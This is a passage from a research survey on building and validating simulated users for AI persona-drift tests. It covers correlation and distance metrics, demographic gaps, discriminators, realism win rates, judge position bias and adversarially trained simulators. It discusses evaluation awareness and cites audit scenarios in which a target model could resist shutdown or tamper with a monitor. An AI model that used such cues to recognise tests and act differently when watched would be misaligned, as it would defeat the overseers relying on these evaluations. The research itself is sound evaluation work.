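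In one study, nine models simulated users in 2,000 English conversations, using 50 different prompts. The researchers calculated how well the simulated messages correlated with the real ones on 21 measures, including length, punctuation, sentiment and topic. The correlations were low overall, and they varied more with the prompt than with the model. Russian and Chinese conversations gave similar results. Simulation worked better when the person's opening message resembled a language model's writing.

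The next message in a conversation is hard for anyone to predict, so the low correlations don't prove that the models' messages were unrealistic. Twelve people attempted the same task and did about as well as the models on vocabulary, meaning and style. They did better on sentence structure and on judging when the other person had left. The models continued the conversation between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, and they were worse than random guessing at predicting when it would end.

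A correlation can also overstate how realistic a simulator is. If a simulator always wrote three times as many words as the person, the correlation for length would be perfect, but the Wasserstein distance would be large. Shuffling the simulated messages among the conversations would destroy the correlation without changing any of the distances. It makes sense to report both measures, especially if a test depends on simulated users reacting appropriately to what the target model has just said.

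### Which people the simulator represents

A simulator can represent some groups of real users better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 participants for most combinations of age and dialect or country. They chose 18 tasks based on how often GPT-4o, as the agent, had completed each one in five runs with a simulated customer, with three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%.

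With speakers of Standard American English, the agent's average success rate was 50.6%, nearly the same as with simulated customers, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The calibration error, which is how much the simulated and human success rates differed at a typical difficulty level, was 11.7 points. With all US participants together, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and in only 39.0% of the tasks in which it had succeeded with them 60% of the time.

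How the researchers chose the tasks explains part of this. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so new runs with simulated customers would probably have included some successes too. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain.

Choosing the tasks this way also can't explain the differences between groups, because everyone drew on the same 18 tasks. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. The gap in success rates between them and speakers of Standard American English remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it was widest among people over 55. Among participants aged 18 to 34, calibration error was largest for Indian participants and speakers of African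 American Vernacular English, at 18.9 points each, followed by Nigerians (17.6), Kenyans (15.6) and speakers of Standard American English (13.0). Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

The agent's success rate also varied with the simulator. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user in 62% of the failures with people, who misunderstood instructions or followed only some of them, and in 40% of those with simulated users.

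It is unknown whether a persona drift estimate would be similarly uneven, but it seems likely enough to check, since a model's manner depends on how people write to it. If a simulator writes polished, standard English for every user it simulates, a drift estimate based on it may describe some groups of users better than others, and this wouldn't be visible in the overall average.

### Does the simulated user react to a bad assistant?

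All these comparisons show how users behave with the assistant they happened to have. Drift is a change in the assistant, so testing for it also requires knowing how users would react to such a change. Someone whose chatbot suddenly becomes mystical or sulky may object, leave or play along, and that reaction affects what the chatbot does next.

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset to test this. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot, producing 4,146 conversations. A good assistant handled about four fifths of the shopping tasks. The rest went to one instructed to be unhelpful and confusing, for example by subtly misreading what the customer wanted or dwelling on irrelevant trivia. Its product search was also deliberately poor. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn.

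People were more frustrated with the bad assistant than with the good one (an average of 0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfied (0.23 versus 0.38). These figures make a counterfactual test possible, in which a researcher builds a simulator from conversations with the good assistant and has it talk to the bad one. If the simulator is valid, its frustration and criticism should rise, and its satisfaction fall, by about as much as people's did.

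Matching averages can't show this. With an 80/20 split between the assistants, the average frustration across all conversations is

0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.08.

A simulator whose frustration is always 0.08, whatever the assistant does, would match that average perfectly. But its frustration wouldn't change between the good assistant and the bad one, while people's changes by 0.10. Matching the whole distribution isn't enough either. A simulator could reproduce every detail of how people behave with the good assistant, including how much they differ from one another, and could still behave differently from people with the bad one, because the data contain no conversations with the bad assistant.

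Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators based on Gemini models. One had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it felt overly annoyed. Another also saw three similar human conversations before writing each message, and a third was trained on human conversations. All three behaved noticeably differently from people, and a classifier trained to spot simulated conversations also distinguished them from people. The two that drew on human data adapted more realistically to an unfamiliar assistant than the prompt-only one.

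The size of the shift also depends on who measures it. Language models that judged the human conversations rated people as less happy with the bad assistant, but by a larger margin than the participants themselves reported. The same judge should rate both people and simulators, because an underreacting simulator could appear to react correctly if a model judge rated its frustration while people's frustration came from a questionnaire.

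Testing any new target model raises a smaller version of this problem. UserLM learned from people who were talking mostly to GPT-3.5, and it may keep behaving as they did even when the target model makes far fewer mistakes. A target model that starts to drift departs further from the training data, because severe drift is rare in ordinary logs.

A researcher could adapt the clothes-shopping design to study drift by preparing two versions of an assistant, one steady and one told to become gradually more grandiose or sullen from turn 5. People and simulated users would talk to both, and the researcher would compare how often each group objects, changes the subject, imitates the new tone or leaves. At the $11 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, 200 human conversations would cost about $2,200. A shopping task with a mildly sullen assistant is safe to try on volunteers, but the results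 might not apply to someone who has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot.

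## Asking judges to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones

Counts and distances only cover features that a researcher has thought to measure. A simulated user could match real ones in message length, feedback and spelling and still immediately seem unnatural to a reader. Researchers therefore also give whole transcripts to a discriminator, which tries to tell the synthetic ones from the real ones. The discriminator can be a prompted language model, a classifier trained on examples of both kinds, or a person.

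### How much depends on the discriminator

Meshi and colleagues tried several discriminators on their clothes-shopping conversations, 4,146 with human users and 3,549 with users played by their three simulators. They trained on four fifths of the conversations and tested on the rest. Their main classifier, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gives each conversation a human-likeness score, its estimate of the probability that the user was a person.

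| Discriminator | Simulated conversations in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with a prompt and no training | all three simulators | 57% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | all three simulators | 92% |
| Gemini trained on all the examples | all three simulators | 99% |
| Gemini trained on the prompted simulator only | fine-tuned simulator | 48% |
| Gemini trained on the fine-tuned simulator only | prompted simulator | 98% |

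Without training, Gemini did only slightly better than answering "human" every time, which would have been right for about 54% of the conversations. The word counter doesn't use the meaning of a conversation, yet it was right 92% of the time, so most of the simulated shoppers could be identified by their choice of words. In Google's summary of the work, Meshi and colleagues also mention flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking as signs of simulation.

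New conversations from the three simulators had an average human-likeness score of 0.004. This is strong evidence that they differ from human conversations, but scores so close to zero are of little use for ranking the simulators, because they all fail. Training a classifier on one simulator and testing it on another is more informative. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator, which was itself trained on human conversations, also detected the prompted simulator. A classifier trained on the prompted simulator did not detect the fine-tuned one, which suggests that the fine-tuned simulator had lost the more obvious faults but kept subtler ones.

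### From accuracy to distance

A discriminator's accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance between real and synthetic transcripts. Let S be the set of transcripts that the discriminator calls synthetic, P(S) the share of real transcripts in that set and Q(S) the share of synthetic ones. If it judges one transcript at a time and half of them are real, its accuracy is

a = ½ Q(S) + ½ (1 − P(S)),

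which rearranges to

Q(S) − P(S) = 2a − 1.

Total variation distance is the largest gap of this kind that any set S can produce. (In the made-up feedback example of the last section, praise made up 50% of simulated messages and 5% of real ones, and that gap of 45 points was the whole distance.) So

total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1.

If a judge has an accuracy of 95% on equal numbers of real and synthetic transcripts, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.9, so they overlap by at most a tenth. If the numbers are unequal, the distance is at least the share of synthetic transcripts the judge catches plus the share of real ones it accepts, minus 1.

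Many tests show the judge a pair instead, one real and one synthetic transcript, and ask which is which. This is easier because the judge can compare them, so the same accuracy proves less. If b is the accuracy on pairs, the minimum is

total variation distance ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − b)),

and 95% of pairs correct implies a distance of only 0.68 or more. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a recent result of this kind from SimulatorArena. With Claude Opus 5 as the simulated user, the judge's accuracy was 42 points away from chance, presumably at about 92%. The distance is then at least 0.6.

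A large distance between synthetic and real transcripts doesn't necessarily matter for drift. If every simulated user wrote "colour" and every real one "color", a classifier could be right every time, but the target model would probably behave the same with both. A classifier may also react to the assistant's half of the transcript. Real WildChat sessions contain replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while synthetic dialogues contain replies from the target model, so a classifier could separate them by recognizing the older model without detecting any difference between the users. Suh and Chang's results are another reason for caution, because their classifier could distinguish one collection of real conversations from another.

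### Why a fooled judge proves little

Low accuracy sets no upper limit on the distance, since a better judge might succeed. In the shopping conversations, the classifier trained only on the prompted simulator accepted 98.8% of the human conversations and 95.9% of the fine-tuned simulator's as human. This result shows only that the distance is at least 0.03. The classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator got every test conversation right, which puts the distance close to 1. A researcher who had only the first classifier might have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had made the simulator realistic.

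Small prompted judges are common because they cost little to run. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tried ten sets of worked examples in the prompt of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and kept the best set. With that set, the judge picked the real conversation over the one with a simulated user in 71% of pairs.

Style ratings can't replace a test of whether a judge can tell synthetic transcripts from real ones. In *MIMESIS*, Claude Opus 5 scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity to people's writing style and 3.90 for similarity to their interaction style. The leading general-purpose models scored higher on these ratings than the paper's own simulator, but the judge found that simulator harder to tell from a person.

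The right judge depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether the target model could recognise the test, the target is the right judge, even if others are more accurate. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the target for this reason. The paper treats the target's performance as close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, because the prompt tells it to look for a test, and treats its unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower limit. To find out whether a set of dialogues resembles deployment, the researcher needs the most accurate judge available.

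### The realism win rate

The usual measure for automated audits is the realism win rate. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) calculates it as follows.

1. They take one transcript from an audit and a set of transcripts from deployment.
2. They show a judge model the audit transcript beside one of the real ones. The prompt explains that one comes from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user, and asks the judge to rank them from least to most realistic.
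3. They repeat this with every real transcript in the set.
4. The win rate is the fraction of pairs in which the judge ranked the audit transcript as the more realistic one. Averaging over many audits gives the win rate of a method.

Petri's ordinary coding audits had an average win rate of 4.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

A rate of 50% means that the judge mistakes the synthetic transcript for the real one half the time, which doesn't prove that the judge can't tell them apart. The judge might choose half of the synthetic transcripts in every comparison and the other half in none. A judge that always chose the second transcript would also produce exactly 50% if the researcher showed every pair in both orders. A rate well above 50% also indicates a mismatch, because the synthetic transcripts fit the judge's idea of a real session better than real sessions do.

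### Real sessions that look like tests

Judges can rate some real transcripts as more realistic than others. Kissane and colleagues collected 30 deployment transcripts: ten from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. They had judge models compare these transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 found the coding sessions most realistic, followed by the conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations, and then the harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

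A synthetic dialogue's win rate should be compared with that of real sessions of the same kind. This matters a great deal for drift tests, whose dialogues are often about loneliness, delusion or the model's inner life. Suppose real conversations with distressed users win only 30% of their comparisons against a general reference set. A perfect imitation would also win 30%, and a researcher who expected 50% would try to fix a fault that wasn't there.

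*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues its audits from real sessions and compares each audit's realism win rate with that of the session it started from. If the rate drops, the continuation has made the transcript less realistic. The reference set contains 20 harmless sessions and 10 in which the assistant misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a transcript as a test. A drift test similarly needs some real transcripts in which the assistant goes out of character. Otherwise, a judge can identify a synthetic transcript from the assistant's strange behaviour alone.

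### How the judge and the reference set change the number

Win rates from different judges aren't comparable. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran ordinary Petri audits on three Claude models and had each model judge its own audits. The win rate was 66% for Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. The target changed along with the judge, but Kissane and colleagues found that changing the target made little difference, while changing the judge made a large one. Haiku's win rate was therefore probably higher because Haiku is a worse judge, not because its audits were more realistic.

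Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the win rate also depends heavily on the real transcripts used for comparison, and that both of their reference sets are small and narrow. One contains 25 of the first author's own Claude Code sessions, and the mixed set contains 30 transcripts. A small set limits precision however many audits a researcher runs, because every audit is compared with the same few real transcripts. In the extreme case, three of 30 real transcripts lose every comparison and the rest never lose. The win rate is then 10%, but the share of deployment transcripts that lose this easily could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 26%. With the same win rate and 100 reference transcripts, the range would be about 5.5% to 17%.

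Synthetic transcripts are harder to pass off as real when the judge compares them with real sessions on the same task. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri to recreate 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When they compared each recreation with all 50 real sessions, the judge mistook the recreation for the real session in 31% of comparisons. The rate was below 20% when they compared each recreation only with the original session for the same task. Different tasks presumably distract the judge, or let a lucky choice of task make up for a poor simulation.

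Even when the judge and the real sessions stay the same, a higher win rate against those sessions doesn't always mean the judge will prefer that test in a direct comparison. The same researchers compared ordinary Petri with a version that ran the target inside a real coding program. Against the matched real sessions, ordinary Petri won slightly more often, 15.8% to 13.6%. But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit side by side, it preferred the version with the real coding program 59% of the time. The researchers found 13 such contradictions among 250 comparisons of individual tasks. In all 13, ordinary Petri had beaten the real session when the two were shown in one order and lost in the other, so the judge's sensitivity to order may partly explain the contradictions.

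Choosing the best of several attempts introduces another bias. Ahlqvist and colleagues let Petri try several approaches per audit and kept the most realistic one. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected approaches had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them but 17.6% on held-out real transcripts, because some had been selected by chance.

### The 2026 test of position effects

Menon (2026), mentored by Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire, tested how fragile the win rate is. Petri produced ten transcripts, five in which the target could resist being shut down and five in which it could tamper with a monitoring system. The real transcripts were ten technical conversations from WildChat. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared every synthetic transcript with every real one in both orders, three times each, for a total of 300 comparisons per judge for each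 scenario.

Both judges found a synthetic transcript more realistic when it came second. The difference between positions was 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet and 7 to 9 for Opus. Sonnet's written reasoning changed with its verdict. It described one transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second. Sonnet also showed this effect on audits made with Kissane and colleagues' method, which supplies Petri with real system prompts and code.

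In a second experiment, the judges scored one transcript at a time for realism, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real). Menon averaged three scores per transcript and calculated how often synthetic transcripts would win if the transcript with the higher average won every pair. No synthetic transcript scored higher than any real one, so the predicted win rate was 0%. The observed win rates in the paired comparisons, averaged over both orders, were 28% and 45% for Sonnet in the two scenarios, and 4.4% and 7% for Opus.

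Position explains only part of that gap. If order were the judge's only source of error, synthetic transcripts would win at half the position effect when averaged over both orders, or at most 21.5% of the time for Sonnet. The actual rates were higher, so synthetic transcripts must also have won when they came first, in at least 6.5% of comparisons in one scenario and 23.5% in the other. Noise probably explains some of the disagreement between the two methods, since averaging three scores removes noise that remains in a single verdict on a pair. But real and synthetic transcripts had very different scores, so noise is unlikely to account for a 45% win rate. Seeing a second transcript seems to make the judge less reliable at a distinction it makes easily when it scores each transcript alone.

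Menon recommends balancing the order and using the win rate only alongside other measures. Menon considers it an open question whether single or paired presentation better reflects the evaluation awareness that researchers worry about. Single presentation has the advantage that a target model in the middle of a conversation also has no second transcript for comparison. But the target model hasn't been prompted to look for a test, so neither setup is very close to its situation.

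The study used only five synthetic transcripts per scenario and two judges from one company. Its real transcripts were also easy cases, because the selection excluded role-play and fiction and required a complex technical task. Absolute scores might separate real from synthetic less cleanly if the real sessions were as odd as the ones in which models drift.

### The case for the win rate

Kissane and colleagues also tried absolute scores but preferred the win rate. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes scored real sessions, including ordinary coding sessions, as almost certainly tests. Its scores also clustered at a few values, mostly near the extremes, so a modest improvement in a test's realism could easily leave its score unchanged. Win rates varied more smoothly from one transcript to the next. Nobody knows what a realism score of 3 means, whereas in a pairwise comparison the real transcript provides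 a standard.

The win rate is better suited to deciding whether a change to a simulator has helped than to measuring realism on its own. Kissane and colleagues found it most useful for such comparisons, and absolute scores and the target's own remarks about being tested also favored the same method. A rise from 5% to 15% with the same judge, the same real transcripts and balanced order probably means the simulator has improved. A rate of 45% by itself could come from a very realistic simulator or from a judge that chooses mostly by position.

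Both sides recommend using several measures. Absolute scores need the same real-versus-real check as win rates. If a judge gives real sessions about loneliness an average of 4, then 4 is the best score to expect for a synthetic session on that topic.

### What human raters have judged

People seem the obvious standard, but in many studies with human raters they judge something other than realism.

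In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues had 107 crowd workers talk to chatbots and rate them from 1 to 10. The workers never saw a simulated user, and GPT-4o did all the realism judging. It saw each pair of transcripts in both orders, and if it chose the same position both times, the researchers used its stated confidence to decide. The workers disagreed about both maths tutoring and writing. Of the 34 pairs of workers who had the same problem and the same model, 56% gave ratings more than a point apart. GPT-4o also rated the workers' conversations, and its average ratings for 27 groups of conversations were close to the workers' in rank order, with correlations of 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents (1 would be the same order). Averaging smooths out most of the disagreement between individuals. The researchers also found that the simulators whose messages looked most like people's weren't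 always the best at predicting people's ratings.

Mehri and colleagues, who compared 24 simulators, showed 15 people 25 sets of three descriptions of user behaviour. Two descriptions in each set came from the same cluster, and participants had to pick out the third. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.74). This shows that the clusters make sense to people. The study didn't test whether the descriptions, which a language model had written, fitted the transcripts, or whether anyone would mistake a simulated user for a real one.

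In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, a single author rated 65 transcripts for how clearly the target said that it was in a test. The average score of two strong model judges had a rank correlation of 0.80 with these ratings, while the correlation for GPT-5.4, an older model, was at most 0.25. The author didn't know which target or method had produced most of the transcripts, but saw the judges' scores and explanations while rating, with the judges' names hidden, which probably raised the agreement. Because there was only one rater, the study also can't show how far people agree with each other. The researchers say that their win rates rest on unvalidated model judgments.

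In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers read 100 real conversations, each with two simulated versions, and chose the version whose user was more faithful to the real one. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same version in 88 of the 100 cases. Agreement was 80.5% when the model had scored the two versions one point apart and 97.4% when the gap was three points or more. The sample excluded pairs that the model had scored equally, which were the hardest for it to tell apart.

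In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years' experience in the service industry directly rated the realism of 200 simulated complaints. The average was 4.12 out of 5, and 85.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5. These scores mean little unless we know how the same people would score real complaints, which may not get top marks either. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 Mini rated 998 real WildChat messages for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information, and they averaged only 4.07 out of 5. Messages that GPT-5 had written in their place averaged 2.94.

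The same paper compares model and human scores for a simulator whose inner workings the researchers shifted in steps towards the role of a user. At the first three settings, people's average scores were 2.23, 2.62 and 3.29, and the model judge's were 1.63, 1.89 and 2.76. People gave higher scores at each setting, but both sets of scores improved with each step.

People and models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Meshi and colleagues compared outside observers' ratings with the ConvApparel shoppers' own reports of how they felt at each turn. For frustration, the shoppers' reports had a correlation of 0.17 with a model judge's ratings and 0.12 with human observers' ratings. The model and the human observers agreed with each other much more, at 0.49. These are Kendall correlations, which run lower than the rank correlations above. If the same is true of realism, human raters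 could agree with a model that a distressed user sounds genuine just because both have the same idea of what distress looks like in writing.

### Sameness across a set

Dialogues that are convincing individually can still be too alike as a set, as in the earlier example of 100 users who have all just lost a job. A simulator that copied one especially convincing real session 100 times would have a win rate above 50%. In practice, the repetition is likely to be less extreme. If every simulated user with insomnia mentions staring at the ceiling, no single transcript looks odd, and a prompted judge that evaluates each pair separately cannot detect the pattern. A classifier trained on hundreds of examples can learn that the phrase marks a simulated user. This may be one reason training improved the shopping classifier so much.

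Judges are also more accurate when they see several transcripts from the same source. Suppose simulated users end half of their dialogues with thanks and real users end a tenth of theirs that way. A judge that uses only this clue will be right 70% of the time on single transcripts. If it sees ten transcripts from one source and calls the source synthetic when at least three end with thanks, it will be right about 94% of the time.

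A group comparison should contain equal numbers of real and synthetic transcripts. Kissane and colleagues tried hiding one audit transcript among many real ones but abandoned the approach. Long transcripts exceeded the model's context window, and the judge seemed to look for the transcript that differed most from the others instead of the one that was a test. For example, its output mentioned that the audit was much longer than the WildChat conversations around it. Using two sets of ten transcripts, with only the users' messages included, would mostly avoid both problems.

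The set-level distances in the earlier sections are still a more direct check than asking judges, because they show which behaviours a simulator repeats and which it leaves out.

### A protocol for a drift test

1. **Match the real sessions.** For each synthetic dialogue, find real ones on a similar topic and of similar length. Include real sessions in which the assistant drifted, if any are available. Aim for 100 or more, and keep some aside for a final check.
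2. **Remove irrelevant clues.** Put all transcripts into the same format and delete dates and model names. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that merely moving the system prompt from after the conversation to before it changed win rates. Run the comparison a second time with the users' messages alone, since old and new assistants are easy to tell apart.
3. **Compare real sessions with each other.** This gives the rate that a perfect simulator would reach for each kind of conversation, and it shows which subjects the judge mistakes for tests.
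4. **Show every pair in both orders.** Report the win rate for each position as well as the average. If the verdict flips when the order changes, count the pair as undecided and report how many there were.
5. **Use several judges.** The target model shows whether it could recognise the test, and a strong model from another company guards against its peculiarities. A classifier trained on part of the data is likely to find what both miss. Ask each model one question at a time, because Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the same judge matched human ratings less well when it scored 40 qualities at once. Have at least three people judge some of the same pairs, and report how often they agree.
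6. **Calculate honest confidence intervals.** Fifty dialogues compared with 30 real sessions make 1,500 comparisons but contain far less information than 1,500 independent ones. Draw new samples of the dialogues and of the real sessions, with repeats allowed, recalculate the win rate, and do this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Where several dialogues share a persona, draw whole personas.
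7. **Record the judges' reasons and test them.** A judge's explanation may not be what drove its choice. If it says that the user is too polite, edit the politeness out of a few transcripts and ask again. If the verdicts don't change, politeness wasn't what gave those transcripts away.

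## Making synthetic dialogues more realistic

The easiest way to make a simulated user more realistic is to rewrite its prompt, but this often fixes only easily counted features such as message length. *AutoSim* (2026) describes a simulated user of a conversational search engine that wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried an instruction to be terse, examples of real short messages, and a loop that repeatedly revised the prompt. These changes shifted the summary statistics, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions with an AUROC of at least 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding the examples left the AUROC at 0.94.

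Other remedies replace the model that writes the messages, supply parts of a real environment, or use more computation on each message. Most of the evidence comes from coding, customer service, sycophancy and mental-health support. None of these experiments measured persona drift as an outcome.

### Better wording from base models

Companies train chat models to write like assistants, and these models still sound like assistants when they play users. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, do so less. In a companion experiment to Kissane and colleagues' coding audits, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program therefore used base models to write user messages. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describe the opening message of each of many WildChat conversations, then trained base models to turn the descriptions back into messages. Instead of training another base model, Llama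 3.1 405B, they put many pairs of descriptions and messages in its prompt. The base models' messages were much harder for Claude Opus 4.5 to tell from real ones than Haiku's were, even when Haiku was also given many examples.

The researchers then gave the Llama model to Petri's auditor as a tool for sycophancy audits. The auditor described a message, received one or more drafts and sent one to the target model. The researchers ran ten audits of up to 30 turns for each of five scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared these audits with 25 WildChat conversations whose users were in odd or vulnerable situations. The realism win rate rose from 23% to 47% when Claude was given only the first user message, but didn't improve when it was given the full transcripts.

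To find out why, the researchers read the judge's reasoning, picked out the recurring complaints and had another model count them. Complaints about unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21% of transcripts to 7%. The judge still often complained that the conversation followed too tidy a narrative arc and that the scenario looked like a test of harmful behaviour.

The researchers found that when the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, its complaints were also often about harmful content, but rarely about a tidy arc or odd user behaviour. The complaints about harmful content therefore partly reflect a bias that also affects real sessions, and better writing can't remove it. The tidy arc is more clearly a fault in the audits.

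In a drift test, the course of the conversation probably matters more than the opening message. If a simulated user in distress gets steadily worse for fifteen turns, the target model has no occasion to return to its usual character, even if each message sounds natural.

Real messages also have to be given to the simulator in a form it can use. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a file of WildChat messages from vulnerable users as inspiration for its own messages, but this did not substantially improve realism, even in the first message.

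### Training a model for the user's role

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of the whole conversation. It came closest to real users on several of Liu and colleagues' measures. They trained it on 343,951 English WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, and the model learned to write each user message from the summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce an end marker where the user had stopped, so a conversation with four user messages yields five training examples. The summaries are deliberately general, because a simulator that receives all the details just repeats them.

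UserLM is much better than prompted chat models at staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. UserLM stayed in role in 94% of cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. If the simulator starts answering questions, the conversation becomes one between two assistants, which is a poor way to measure drift. UserLM was also far better at predicting where people end a conversation. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real endings it identified with the share of its predicted endings that were right, was 64, compared with 1 for GPT-4o.

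GPT-4o scored 57.4% as an assistant on maths and coding tasks when UserLM played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic, but the experiment had no human users for comparison. UserLM also often added demands that weren't in the task, such as a name for a function. People do this too, but these demands change what the assistant has to do.

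*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) had human results to compare against, from customer-service conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. The agent succeeded with 61% of the human customers. Its success rate differed from that by 39 points when UserLM played the customer, and by 21 points when an ordinary Llama model of the same size did so without a persona. UserLM also isn't always as vague as its training suggests. Zhou and colleagues counted 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per turn for UserLM, compared with 2.6 for people.

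Long dialogues pose a further problem because the simulator was trained on examples of at most 2,048 tokens. If the target model's replies average 200 tokens and the user's messages 20, a dialogue exceeds that length at about turn 10.

### Profiles of real people

A researcher can also keep an ordinary chat model as the simulator and tell it how a particular person writes. For *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) selected 21,637 English conversations with GPT-4o from WildChat-4.8M, each at least three turns long. GPT-4o then wrote profiles for nearly all of the 7,311 users, each with up to 15 instructions and examples from the user's own messages. One instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm" or "ahh".

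In 600 conversations, a simulated user pursued the same goal as a real one, and a judge decided whether the two matched on five aspects of behaviour. Giving the simulated user a profile raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile, while the average for the other four aspects rose from about 7% to 33%. Linguistic style, which includes phrasing and typing errors, remained the hardest to reproduce, at 26%.

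Part of this gain may come from leakage. The researchers deleted examples that came from the conversation under test but kept the instructions. In 150 cases, the user had contributed only one conversation, so every example was deleted and the remaining instructions described the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to match. A profile would presumably fit a user's next conversation less well.

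The examples are meant to prevent exaggeration by showing how strongly a person expresses a behaviour, which a written instruction often leaves open. Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that simulators overact written behavioural instructions, and that each model does so differently. When the instruction was to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. The instructions built into τ-bench more than doubled the length of GPT-5-mini's messages, from 514 to 1,218 characters, and raised its rate of frustrated wording from 2.1% to 16.7%. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

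This is a serious problem for drift tests, which rely on personas who are in despair or convinced of a grand theory. Two teams could give the same persona to different simulators and end up with very different users. If one team then measured less drift, its target model might be steadier, or its simulator might just exaggerate the persona less.

Mehri and colleagues tried the simpler step of combining pairs of simulators whose behaviours complement each other. This can bring a set of dialogues closer to the range of real behaviour, but each dialogue is as unrealistic as before.

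### Training the simulator against a detector

Researchers can also train a simulator to fool a discriminator. The Anthropic fellows tried this with their message generator, alternating updates to the generator and the discriminator after every batch, but the training was unstable and they gave up. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had more success with a few large rounds in *DIAL* (2025). Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which runs a mental-health support chatbot called Ash, and they used sessions from users who had agreed to research use.

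1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to write the users' messages in up to 160,000 real sessions, given each user's profile and summaries of earlier sessions.
2. The simulator produced new sessions, and a discriminator learned to tell them from real ones. After each user message, the discriminator estimates the probability p that the session is real.
3. Each message t received a score for how far it moved that estimate:

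   r(t) = log(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) − log(p(t−1) / (1 − p(t−1))).

A negative score means that the message made the session look more synthetic.
4. For the two messages with the lowest scores, the simulator wrote eight alternatives. The researchers kept pairs in which one version had a positive score and the other a negative one, and trained the simulator to prefer the version with the positive score.
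5. They trained a new discriminator on the improved simulator's sessions and repeated the process, for three rounds in total.

In the first step, the simulator became more repetitive as the training data grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions. The share of distinct word pairs in its messages fell from 78% to 73%. The adversarial rounds raised it to between 82% and 84%, closer to the 87% for real users.

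Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues also compared simulated and real failure rates, which makes this study more informative than most. They had GPT-5 label faults in 14 chatbots' messages to real and simulated users. The correlation between the two sets of failure rates was 0.53 before the adversarial training and 0.69, 0.82 and 0.78 after successive rounds. Llama without special training reached 0.63. With only 14 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.83 for the lowest of these correlations and from 0.51 to 0.94 for the highest, so the ranking of the simulators is quite uncertain. The trained simulators' overall failure rates were also close to the real ones, which a correlation alone wouldn't show. Prompted models produced much lower rates because the users they simulated were too compliant.

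Team members who already knew the simulators' typical patterns compared real and simulated sessions side by side. They identified the real one 67% of the time before the adversarial rounds and 55% of the time after the third round. With 100 pairs, 55% is indistinguishable from guessing.

The discriminator was more accurate on longer sessions. Against the second-round simulator, its accuracy rose from 54% at turn 1 to 67% at turn 5, 76% at turn 10 and about 90% at turn 25. A longer session gives the discriminator more evidence, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator became less realistic as the session went on. But a target model in a long drift test also receives that evidence, so a simulator that passes for human over three turns could still be easy to recognise by turn 15.

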